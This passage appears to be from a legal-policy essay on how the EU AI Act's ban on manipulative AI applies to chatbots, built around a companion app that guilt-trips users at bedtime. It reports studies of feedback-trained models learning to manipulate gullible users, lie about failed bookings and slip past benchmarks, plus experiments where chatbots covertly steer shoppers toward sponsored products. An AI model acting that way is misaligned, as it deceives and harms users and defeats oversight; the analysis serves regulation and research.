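An investigator usually cannot observe *U*, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that the purpose of the first reply was to get the user to seek help.

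For the companion app, an investigator could run three versions of the same conversation a thousand times each. In the first, the user types that she is going to bed. In the second, she adds that she has decided to stay and chat for another hour first. In the third, she adds something irrelevant, such as that she has just fed the cat. Suppose the model uses guilt in 320 conversations of the first kind, 15 of the second and 310 of the third. The irrelevant sentence barely changed the rate, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the drop in the second version. Guilt nearly vanished only when the user had said she would stay, which is good evidence that its purpose was to make her stay. If guilt appeared about 300 times in all three versions, it would look more like a habitual response to any mention of bed.

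The test can mislead in both directions. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it complied, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The added sentence more plausibly made the dangerous content obvious, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had been trying to teach bomb-making. Something similar could happen with the goodnight message, since a user who is staying gives the model no farewell to react to.

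As a follow-up test, the investigator could add a note to the model's memory saying that guilt makes this user leave sooner and jokes make her stay. If the model switches from guilt to jokes, its replies depend on what keeps her in the conversation. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that a system appears to be planning if it adapts to maintain its influence.

An unchanged reply does not clear the company either. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but would not give if donating achieved only one of these. A guilt trip might similarly serve to prolong the chat, sell a subscription and win a good rating, so the chatbot might still use it if one of these outcomes were guaranteed. Searching inside a model for hidden objectives can produce a different kind of evidence, but it is harder to obtain.

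### Training that singled out the gullible

The best-known demonstration that training can produce manipulation nobody asked for is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained it on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process. The conversations began from about 128,000 starting points and lasted only one or two turns.

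Training covered four settings. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval for it. When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It left out the risks when advising users who were unsure about choices such as trying cigarettes, and it agreed enthusiastically with users who had strong political opinions. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

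The finding that matters most for the ban is that, in the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only with users who would reward it for doing so. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users "gameable" in this way and gave them background traits that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The model used these hints to recognise them, and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The targeting also appeared when the hints did not describe the users as gullible.

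Standard tests mostly failed to detect the behaviour. Even when every simulated user was gameable, the trained models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When 2% of users were gameable, any difference disappeared.

Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users, nearly always supposedly for their own good. A prosecutor would want to use this as evidence, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues decline to treat it as proof of intent.

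The users were simulated, which is an obvious weakness. The researchers wrote the rules under which these users approved of harmful advice, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often real people give them. The models were also small by today's standards, though larger ones of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that companies repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information to everyone. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that AI agents with hidden incentives measurably shift people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. That finding is evidence of influence on real people, but it does not show that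 training on feedback creates the hidden incentives.

The closest real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after release, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal limiting sycophancy. Before launch, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in trials liked it.

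### How far "merely incidental" stretches

The exception for "merely incidental" manipulation requires precautions only against significant harm that is reasonably likely. An easy case would be a chatbot that produces one guilt trip in 50,000 farewells, in no particular pattern, after its maker tested for such messages, but most real disputes will be less clear.

Suppose the companion company simulates 10,000 farewells before launch, and the model uses guilt in 3,000 of them. In a later trial, real users stay twelve minutes longer when the model uses guilt. Nobody designed the behaviour, but the product lead sees both results and launches anyway. The behaviour is hard to call incidental once the company knows how often it happens and has measured the benefit. In paragraph 110, on the neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerable groups, the Commission treats providers as exploiting people if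 they know that their system unlawfully discriminates against those people and is likely to cause significant harm, but do not correct it. The same reasoning should apply to the ban on manipulative techniques.

The company's best reply is that losing twelve minutes of sleep does little harm, so it had no duty to take measures. This argument would not make the guilt trips incidental, but it might defeat the case because harm is a separate condition.

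Williams and colleagues tried two remedies for the problem, and neither was reliable. Adding safety examples, even as up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead. A company that added safety data, saw better scores and stopped there might sincerely believe it had solved the problem. Whether its measures were "appropriate" should depend on whether it checked the conversations in which the behaviour had appeared. Only the company that trained the model can easily do this, because outsiders do not know which situations the training covered.

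Rarity is also a poor guide to whether manipulation is incidental, because manipulation can be rare when it is closely targeted. If a model manipulates every gullible user and nobody else, and 2% of users are gullible, a random sample of 500 conversations will contain about ten manipulative ones. A company could present these as noise, but sorting the conversations by type of user would show a rate of 100% among gullible users and zero among everyone else.

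A company could also blame its users. If pranksters upvote guilt trips until the model adopts them, nobody at the company wanted the result, and the reward signal worked as designed. Under paragraph 96, factors outside a provider's control that it could not reasonably foresee do not count against it. But after *LLM Hypnosis* was published, a provider that retrains on public ratings would struggle to argue that it could not foresee this risk. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues more broadly that well-known failures of earlier chatbots make such problems "readily *foreseeable* in a new product launch".

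### Risky agents without intentions

Looking for a purpose inside a model may be the wrong approach. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so a law that depends on intention could let the programs' users escape liability. They propose objective standards instead, with the duties falling on people and companies. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed it took reasonable care.

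Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law considers a speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how threatening his messages were, because without that requirement other people might be afraid to speak lawfully. A chatbot cannot be frightened into silence, so they see no reason to extend that protection to it. This argument is persuasive for the chatbot but less so for the company behind it, which heavy fines may well make overcautious.

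The presumption of intent would make the goodbye case much easier to prove, since keeping lonely people up late is a foreseeable result of guilt-tripping them. But it would also apply to a chatbot that honestly recommends a cheaper phone contract, since people switching is a foreseeable result of that advice. The presumption can therefore establish purpose, but the regulator must still show that the technique was manipulative.

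In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) criticise Ayres and Balkin for denying that AI behaviour can be intentional. The disagreement is smaller than this criticism suggests, because Ayres and Balkin are also willing to ascribe intentions, and both pairs want humans to remain responsible. Gervais and Nay treat intent as a legal tool for allocating responsibility, and propose that courts weigh five factors: how independently the system acts, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design invites reliance, how opaque it is, and where the company deploys it.

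Persistence is the most useful of these for the goodbye case. Gervais and Nay ran fifty trials in which they made one approach after another fail, and their AI agents kept to the assigned goal every time. The companion chatbot first tried to make the woman feel guilty and then warned her about losing her history. If it regularly moves from one tactic to the next when users repeat that they are leaving, that sequence is better evidence of an aim than either message alone.

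Opacity is a harder problem, because no developer can fully explain why a large model wrote a particular sentence. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts may draw adverse inferences when a company controls a system but cannot explain its behaviour. A broad version of this rule would count against every developer. It would be fairer to draw the inference only when a company failed to run a test it could have run, such as the three versions of the goodnight conversation.

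This matters most when two companies share the work. Ayres and Balkin would fit each company's duty to its role, so that one is responsible for training the model and another for adapting it or offering it to the public. The Lisbon start-up may never learn what reward signal shaped the model it rents, but it can still read users' complaints and test how its app responds when they say goodnight. A national authority could build its case on those complaints and the app's responses without finding out what the American developer had rewarded.

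## What could be subliminal in a conversation

The word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) does not apply to subliminal techniques. So a regulator who could show that the companion chatbot influenced the woman subliminally would not have to determine whose purpose was behind the goodnight message. But the Act does not define "subliminal", and the word may not cover much of a typed conversation.

### Unseen stimuli and unnoticed influence

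A stimulus can be too brief or too faint to perceive, like a word that flashes on a screen for a hundredth of a second or a whisper under loud music. A person can also perceive a stimulus without noticing how it influences them. A shopper might read every word of a chatbot's advice without realising that a publisher paid for the top recommendation. Text chat offers few ways to hide a stimulus, because the words stay on the screen, but many ways to influence people without their noticing.

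The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include both hidden stimuli and things that people can consciously perceive. The hidden stimuli listed in paragraph 65 include flashed images, masked sounds, faint physical sensations and pictures hidden inside other pictures. The paragraph also lists two techniques that don't need a hidden stimulus. Misdirection draws attention to one thing so that people miss another, and "temporal manipulation" alters people's sense of time and makes them impatient or dependent. A companion app that covers the phone's clock and ends every reply with a question might distort a user's sense of time, though the user can see everything it does. In paragraph 64, the Commission also places subliminal techniques "below or above" the threshold of awareness, which makes sense only if the term includes things that people consciously perceive.

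### A narrow and a wide definition

Psychologists mostly use the word "subliminal" narrowly. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, define subliminal techniques as methods that use stimuli below a person's perception threshold. They found three in the research literature: flashing a stimulus very briefly, masking it with another, and conceptual priming, which exposes people to words or images that bring related ideas to mind. Conceptual priming fits their definition poorly. In the best-known experiment, participants could read the words about old age and were unaware only of the supposed connection between those words and how fast they walked afterwards.

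*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) explains the narrow definition with two thresholds. A stimulus passes the objective threshold when it is strong enough to affect behaviour, and the subjective threshold when the person is aware of having perceived it. A subliminal stimulus passes only the objective threshold. In one experiment the paper describes, faint vibrations in a car's seat and seatbelt signalled to drivers how much energy they were using. Driving economy appeared to improve even among drivers who reported feeling nothing.

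They then propose a much wider definition for designers of AI systems. On this definition, a technique is subliminal if it aims to influence someone who is likely to remain unaware of at least one of these:

1. the attempt to influence them
2. how the influence works
3. its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs

The Commission's general description in paragraph 65 is nearly identical.

One objection to the wide definition is that it seems to make ordinary conversation subliminal, because most influence is partly unnoticed. Few people could say how a friend's tone of voice or a well-chosen example changed their mind. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that many AI systems, such as those that compress video, do not influence decisions. They add that a "technique" has to produce unawareness predictably, not just occasionally, and that the ban also requires distortion and harm.

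These replies work better for AI in general than for chatbots, which routinely talk to people about their decisions. Bermúdez and colleagues would count messages as subliminal if a company refined them through repeated A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, and many commercial chatbots come close to meeting that description. The requirements of distortion and harm narrow the ban, but the word "subliminal" then adds almost no further limit.

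The legal text has also changed since they wrote. They relied on a draft recital about "other subliminal techniques" that people are unaware of or cannot resist. The final Recital 29 instead refers to "other manipulative or deceptive techniques", and Article 5 now lists those separately from subliminal ones. If "subliminal" covered every influence whose workings people do not understand, a regulator could relabel almost any manipulative technique as subliminal and avoid having to show that it was "purposefully" manipulative. A court is unlikely to accept that, but it might accept a middle position in which "subliminal" includes influence attempts that people do not notice at all, and excludes those they notice without understanding how they work.

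### What hidden messages can do

The popular belief that subliminal messages are powerful comes largely from a fabrication. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" during films for 1/3000 of a second every five seconds. He reported that Coca-Cola sales had risen by 18.1% and popcorn sales by 57.7% among more than 45,000 cinemagoers. He could never reproduce the result, and in 1962 he admitted that it was a gimmick to save his failing business.

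Later research found much weaker effects. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) cites an older meta-analysis that put the correlation between subliminal advertising and consumer choice at 0.059. If two drinks were equally popular overall, that correlation would mean that about 53% of people exposed to a hidden message chose the advertised drink, compared with 47% of people who were not exposed. A larger replication of the walking speed experiment, which used automatic timing, did not find the effect.

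Some positive results remain. *Subliminal Priming* (Elgendi, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) discusses work by Karremans and colleagues in which a subliminal brand name made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were thirsty. Similarly, Bermúdez and colleagues report that hidden stimuli seem to trigger only actions people already intend to take, and that the effects tend to vanish within about a tenth of a second.

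Zhong and colleagues suggest that AI might strengthen these techniques by fitting the timing and content of a stimulus to each user, but they found no concrete evidence that anyone had used AI this way. If a chatbot app flashed words at its users, a regulator could easily prove the technique condition, because a screen recording would show the frames and the company would struggle to give an innocent explanation for them. The regulator would also have to show that such a weak stimulus materially distorted a decision. Replication Index argues that open persuasion tailored to the individual is the more credible danger, and the evidence supports that.

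### Five chatbot cases

**Tone in voice mode.** A voice chatbot might sound sadder whenever a user mentions leaving. The user can hear the tone, so it is not subliminal in the narrow sense. The European Commission lists background audio that raises anxiety as a manipulative technique in paragraph 68, and a change of voice seems to belong in the same category. A sound the user cannot hear would be subliminal. When the Commission first proposed the ban in 2021, its example was an inaudible sound in a lorry cab that pushes the driver to drive for longer than is safe.

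**The order of options** can influence what people choose. Bermúdez and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which rearranging the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, while many participants noticed nothing. Putting the most profitable option first could count as misdirection under the wide definition, but putting the most relevant one first should not, even though users are equally unaware of how the ranking works.

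**A hidden sponsor.** If a chatbot favours a product because its maker paid, the user reads the whole recommendation without noticing the attempt to sell. This is the best candidate for a subliminal technique in text, if the court accepts the middle position. Regulators may still find it simpler to treat it as deception, or to use EU consumer law, which already bans undisclosed paid placement in search results.

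A companion chatbot might gradually mirror a user's mood, with its replies growing gloomier over several weeks as the user's messages do. Each reply looks sympathetic, and only someone who reads the whole history would see the drift. Friends do this to each other too, so a regulator would need to show that the app does it systematically and that the mirroring steers users towards something, such as longer sessions.

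Hidden text, such as a system prompt or a stored note about the user's loneliness, acts on the model rather than on the user, who reads only the reply. Nearly every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, so the presence of hidden text cannot be enough to show that a chatbot used subliminal techniques.

The woman in the goodbye case could plainly see the guilt trip, so it is not subliminal in any useful sense. Only the second and third parts of the wide definition could cover it.

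### Do people notice when a chatbot steers them?

Hidden sponsorship is also the case researchers have tested most directly, and companies have an incentive to try it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when gently instructed to favour a sponsored flight, recommended it even though it was about twice the price. Neither fact shows that a company is secretly steering its users, but most of the models tested will evidently favour a sponsor when instructed to.

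*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether shoppers notice when a system promotes particular products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who said yes named the books they thought the system had promoted.

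| What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

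The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, which accounts for most of the low scores. When the chatbot persuaded without a label, only 22.3% of people reported bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. When it also hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias.

The models' tactics help to explain this. The choice of a sponsored book was most strongly associated with caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them, and less with praise for the sponsored ones. Shoppers can notice gushing praise much more easily than they can notice that the chatbot has made a good book sound dull. Making the other books sound dull is close to what the Commission means by misdirection. However, Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics experimentally, so they cannot say that the tactics caused people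 to choose the sponsored books.

An earlier experiment found far more awareness. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Britain discussed two Haruki Murakami novels with GPT-4, which had instructions to favour one of them. About 61% noticed the steering, and 96.3% of those named the favoured book. But these participants had only two books to consider, knew that the assistant served a seller with preferences, and could earn £2 for answering correctly. Whether most people notice therefore depends on how researchers set up the task and ask the question.

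People can also notice a product without recognising an advertisement. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that worked brands into its answers. Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertisements. Among those whose chatbot displayed a "Sponsored" label, 27 noticed the label and 29 did not.

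Covert influence can also change opinions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays, many with an autocomplete tool that suggested slanted text. In the first experiment, opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Most users called the tool balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The tool was not a chatbot, and the researchers measured only short-term effects.

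### How to test for unawareness

Laboratory researchers check people's reports of what they saw with a forced-choice test, in which everyone has to answer, including people who say they saw nothing. In *Subliminal Semantic Processing of Grasping Actions*, a 2026 experiment with masked words, participants picked the right answer 50.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Both Werner's and Salvi's teams asked only people who reported steering what it favoured. Werner's team assumed that half of the others would have guessed correctly, and so estimated that 78.4% would be correct overall. But people with a vague suspicion may well say they noticed no steering and still guess what it favoured correctly more than half the time.

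In an invented test, a regulator asks 400 people to choose between two phone contracts with a chatbot's help. For 200 of them, the chatbot favours one contract, which a coin toss selects. The other 200 use a neutral version. The questions afterwards move from general to specific, because a specific question gives the game away:

1. Did anything about the conversation seem odd?
2. Was the chatbot trying to steer you?
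3. Which contract was it favouring? (Everyone must choose one.)

On the second question, 60 people in the steered group say yes, which is 30%. That looks like partial awareness until the regulator checks the neutral group, where 50 people, or 25%, also say yes. Researchers summarise such a comparison with a measure called *d′*, which *The role of attention in subliminal semantic processing* uses to check that people could not see its masked numbers:

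*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *d′* is −0.52 − (−0.67) = 0.15, which is close to zero, the value that would mean people could not tell whether they were being steered. If only 10 people in the neutral group had said yes, *d′* would be 1.12, and most of the 60 yes answers would reflect real detection.

The third question can show that some people who denied noticing anything knew the right contract. If all 140 people in the steered group who denied noticing anything were guessing, about 70 should name the right contract, and the number would rarely exceed 82. Suppose that 91 get it right. If some of them knew and the rest guessed, about 42 knew, because 42 plus half of the remaining 98 makes 91. The regulator should then claim that about 98 of the 200 were unaware, not 140.

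People might name the contract the chatbot favoured just because the chatbot had made them like it. To check this, the regulator can look separately at those who chose the other contract. If they also tend to name the favoured one, they probably detected the steering.

If 72 of the 140 had been right, the result would be consistent with guessing, but it would not prove that nobody knew. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as 60%, which would mean that one in five knew and the rest guessed. The masked-word experiment has a similar weakness. The Bayes factor for its awareness test, which measures how well the data fit one explanation compared with another, was 1.01, so the data fitted awareness and unawareness about equally well. Boredom can also hide awareness. *Supraliminal But Not Subliminal Distracters Bias Working Memory Recall* notes that people may stop trying during long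 runs of very hard trials, so a regulator should mix in some easy ones and pay for correct answers.

The regulator could also tell another group of users beforehand which contract the chatbot will favour. If they resist the steering and the uninformed users do not, the technique probably works partly because users are unaware of it. If both groups choose alike, the influence does not depend on being hidden. Existing results point mostly to the second outcome. The label and warning made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, and warnings did not protect the writers in Williams-Ceci's. A company could use such results to argue that its technique was not subliminal. The regulator could answer that a label reveals the sponsor but not the tactic of making rival products sound dull, or it could argue instead that the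 technique was manipulative and that people cannot resist it even when they are aware of it. The second argument would reopen the dispute about "purposefully".

### "I did not notice"

A complainant's statement that she noticed nothing is therefore weak evidence by itself. She may have noticed at the time and forgotten, or had a suspicion too faint to mention. Bermúdez and colleagues point out that people differ in how sure they need to be before they report having perceived something. She may also deny noticing because she is embarrassed or hopes for a refund.

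Whether people report noticing an influence also depends on when and how often they are asked. *Listeners and Readers Generalize Their Experience With Word Meanings Across Modalities* reports a study of how earlier sentences affect later word associations. None of the 78 participants identified the priming when researchers first asked, but at least eight did when asked again after another task. An investigator who interviews a user months after a conversation, when she has already read about the case in the news, cannot easily establish what she knew at the time.

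People could also sincerely say "I did not notice" about a great deal of harmless influence. For example, someone who took a chatbot's good advice about a phone contract could rarely say which sentence persuaded them.

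## Showing that a decision was distorted and that harm followed

A regulator that has proved a chatbot used a prohibited technique must still prove each step connecting that technique to significant harm. A guilt trip that every user ignores, for example, does not breach Article 5(1)(a), because it harms nobody.

| Link | Possible evidence in the goodbye case | Likely reply from the company |
|---|---|---|
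| From technique to impaired judgement | The woman believed that the app would delete her history | She could have checked the settings |
| From impaired judgement to a different decision | Users who get a plain goodnight buy the plan less often | She had looked at the paid plan twice that week |
| From decision to significant harm | Months of short nights and cancelled visits to friends | She slept badly before she installed the app |

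A regulator that proves a manipulative objective does not have to find someone whose decision the chatbot has already changed, but it must still show that harm is reasonably likely.

A case that depends on three links is weaker than any one of them. If the evidence makes each link 80% likely and the links are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### The same chatbot without the technique

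Nobody can observe what the woman would have done if the chatbot had simply wished her goodnight. A regulator can compare groups of users instead, and measure distortion as a difference between two probabilities:

*D* = *P*(decision, with the technique) − *P*(decision, with the same chatbot lacking the technique)

Suppose 1,000 users say goodnight to a chatbot that guilt-trips them, and 340 stay for at least another hour. Another 1,000 users, randomly assigned to a version that just says goodnight back, also say goodnight, and 220 stay that long. *D* is 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12, so the guilt trip raises the chance of staying by 12 percentage points.

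The two versions should differ only in the technique. If the second version is also colder and slower, the 12 points include the effects of warmth and speed, which are lawful. If it urges people to get some sleep, the comparison overstates the guilt trip's effect.

The result does not prove that guilt kept this particular woman up. Of the 34 users in every 100 who stayed, about 22 would have stayed after a plain goodnight too. The other 12, or 35% of the 34, stayed because of the guilt. The true share may be higher, because 12 is a net figure. If guilt also drove away 5 people who would otherwise have stayed, it must have kept 17 who would otherwise have left. The ban covers distortion of a group's behaviour as well as one person's, so the regulator can use the group figure even if nobody can say which users stayed because of the guilt.

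The company may prefer to compare its app with no app. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 similar people without the app are still up an hour later, mostly watching television. On that comparison, the guilt-tripping chatbot adds only 4 percentage points. But this measures the effect of having the app. Without the guilt-tripping, the chatbot would have left people better rested than television does, and the comparison subtracts that benefit from the effect of the guilt-tripping.

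The same mistake can hurt an innocent company. If an honest chatbot explains phone contracts so well that 40% of its users switch, compared with 10% of people who had no help, no prohibited technique caused the 30-point difference.

The European Commission's guidelines are not entirely consistent about which comparison to make. Paragraph 72 refers to behaviour that would not have happened without "the interaction with the AI system or the deceptive AI generated content", and the first half of that phrase suggests comparing what the person did with what they would have done without the chatbot. Paragraphs 76 and 84 tie the distortion to the technique, which fits Article 5 better because the Act bans techniques rather than chatbots.

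The choice of baseline can change the measured effect. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book was 34.4 points higher with a chatbot instructed to persuade than with a neutral one, and 4.4 points higher with the neutral chatbot than with a search page. The 34.4 points may not all be distortion, because a chatbot instructed to persuade can also use honest arguments.

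### Where lawful persuasion ends

A difference in decisions doesn't prove that the technique impaired anyone's judgement. In paragraph 79, the Commission describes an informed decision as one based on an understanding of the available options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on the person's behaviour. Investigators could easily test whether the false warning about the woman's history impaired this understanding by asking users what they think will happen to their conversations if they don't pay. If 70% of those who saw the warning expect the app to delete their conversations, compared with 5% of those who didn't, the warning has impaired users' understanding of their options.

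The guilt trip doesn't mislead her about the facts, since she knows what time it is and what the plan costs. A regulator could check whether people stand by their decisions. If 40% of those who subscribed after a guilt trip cancel within a week, compared with 10% of other new subscribers, that suggests the guilt overrode their judgement, although people also regret decisions they made freely.

The Commission's account of lawful persuasion, in paragraphs 127 to 131, is less exact than its definition of distortion. Besides openness and accuracy, the Commission considers consent, since people who know about an attempt to influence them can agree to it. Its example is a language-learning app whose users freely agree to subliminal techniques that help them learn faster. It also expects persuasion to benefit both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.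 A practice that complies with data protection and consumer law is less likely to fall under the ban.

None of these features is enough to decide a case by itself. Nearly every sale benefits the seller, and a manipulator may sincerely want to help. Accuracy and openness are the most useful in an investigation because a regulator can check them against the product.

An accurate but one-sided argument can mislead, depending on what it omits and what the user expects from the chatbot. Suppose someone asks which phone contract to choose, and the chatbot lists three real advantages of the longest one without mentioning that its price doubles after a year. Every sentence is true, but the user lacks a fact that most people would want. In paragraph 80, the Commission notes that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. If the chatbot openly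 speaks for the phone company, users will expect some salesmanship, though the price increase is still too important to omit. If it presents itself as a neutral adviser, the omission looks much worse. By contrast, someone who asks for the best case for joining a gym has agreed to hear one side.

A warm tone that comforts people and also keeps them talking is usually lawful. Users of a companion app know that it is warm, and most of them chose it for that reason. In paragraph 134, the Commission says that a companion system whose human-like design makes it more appealing and engaging is unlikely to cause significant harm, as long as it does not also use manipulative practices likely to lead to serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Without the warmth, people would probably go to bed earlier, so *D* would be positive, but warmth does not by itself make anyone worse at deciding when to sleep.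 A chatbot that is affectionate all evening but turns cold whenever the user mentions leaving is different, because its affection becomes a reward for staying.

A true warning can frighten people and still improve their judgement. If a user plans to drink heavily after taking sleeping pills, a chatbot that tells her she could stop breathing gives her information she needs to decide whether to drink.

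A case is harder to prove when the warning is true but serves the company. Suppose the companion app does delete the histories of people who don't pay. The woman would surely want to know this, so hiding it would be worse than telling her. But the company created the danger it warns about, and it could have emailed her a month earlier instead of having a sad-sounding companion tell her at midnight. Because the content of the warning is lawful persuasion, a regulator would have to build its case on the timing and the pressure, or challenge the deletion policy under consumer law.

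### The average person and the particular user

People differ in how easily a message sways them, so the regulator has to decide whose judgement to consider. EU consumer law uses the average consumer, a legal standard that means someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, taking into account social, cultural and linguistic factors. Courts use their own judgement to decide how that consumer would typically react, and no authority has to prove that a certain percentage of customers fell for a practice.

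The Commission adopts this benchmark for the manipulation ban in paragraphs 80 and 81, asking regulators to consider whether a technique is likely to impair the judgement of an average member of the group it targets. In paragraph 84 it requires a "sufficient indication" that the effects are likely or possible, based on all the circumstances, existing science and any information about the system's influence in real life. An experiment that puts *D* at 12 points is therefore good evidence of a likely effect, but it is not the legal test. A judge could find distortion without any experiment, or could find that a reasonably circumspect adult would ignore a sulking chatbot even if an experiment suggested otherwise.

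Averages can also hide serious effects on a minority of users. An overall difference of 12 points might mean that guilt mildly influences everyone, or that it raises the chance of staying by 60 points among the loneliest fifth of users and has no effect on the rest. Williams and colleagues observed targeting of 2% of users, which would barely have shown up in an average.

The Commission allows regulators to examine whether a system can undermine a specific person's autonomy when the effect on the average person is difficult or ineffective to assess, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. A companion app that stores a note about a user's loneliness and uses it when she tries to leave could be assessed this way. This approach also fits the Act, which refers to the behaviour of a person or a group and never mentions an average person.

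Companies will object that they cannot design a product around the most fragile person who might use it. This objection is fair if the regulator finds one unusual user and works backwards from her case. It is much less convincing if the product had collected the information that made her easy to influence.

### Cognitive biases in *Compass Banca*

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed how susceptible the average consumer is to psychological influence in a case about bank loans. When customers signed for a loan, Compass Banca, an Italian bank, also gave them a contract for insurance that was mostly unrelated to it. They were free to refuse the insurance, but the Italian competition authority found that many saw the two contracts as a single package, and in 2019 it fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive commercial practice (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22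 Compass Banca*). The authority had wanted seven days between the two signatures, which the bank thought excessive.

On appeal, Italy's highest administrative court asked whether the law should keep treating the average consumer as a perfectly rational economic actor or take account of evidence that people have limited attention and make predictable mistakes. Framing, for instance, makes the same offer look different depending on how it is presented.

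In November 2024, the CJEU's *Compass Banca SpA mod Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024) kept the usual definition of the average consumer but held that even a reasonably observant and circumspect person can have cognitive biases. Under paragraph 57, the authority must still establish that, in the particular circumstances, the practice can affect such a person's consent to the point of materially distorting their behaviour. The risk of a bias is not enough to show this.

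Hinrichs and De Hert consider this threshold rather high, and expect national courts to disagree about when a bias has been "duly established". But the Court asked how the practice could affect a reasonable person in that situation, and did not require proof that customers' decisions had changed. A regulator can show the possible effect with an experiment on similar people or a close analysis of the sale.

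In a chatbot case, then, expert testimony that people hate losing things they already have does not prove that the warning about lost conversations distorted anyone's decision. The regulator must connect that general finding to this message, sent to these users at this time of night. To do so, it can draw on the Court's list of relevant circumstances, which included the borrower's need for money, the complexity of the contracts, the simultaneous offers and the short time for accepting them. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that this list goes well beyond cognitive biases. The woman in the goodbye case was alone and tired, and she had to choose between paying and losing her companion's memories just as she was trying to leave.

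The Court also held that framing can be misleading if it gives customers a false impression, but is not aggressive in itself because it does not necessarily involve pressure. A guilt trip plainly applies pressure, though it may make no false claim about the product. That pressure counts as "undue influence" under the consumer directive only if the trader exploits a position of power over the consumer. A regulator could argue that a user's emotional dependence on a companion chatbot gives the company such a position, but this argument is untested.

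The directive does ban one appeal to guilt outright, which is explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. A regulator enforcing this ban doesn't have to assess how the average consumer would react. But the list of outright bans is exhaustive, so a regulator could not extend this one to a chatbot that says it will be lonely.

*Compass Banca* interprets the consumer directive, not the AI Act, and the Commission describes consumer law only as a possible source of inspiration. A court could therefore adopt a stricter or looser test for chatbots, but it would have to explain why, because the Commission also says that the two laws must work consistently.

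### When harm is significant

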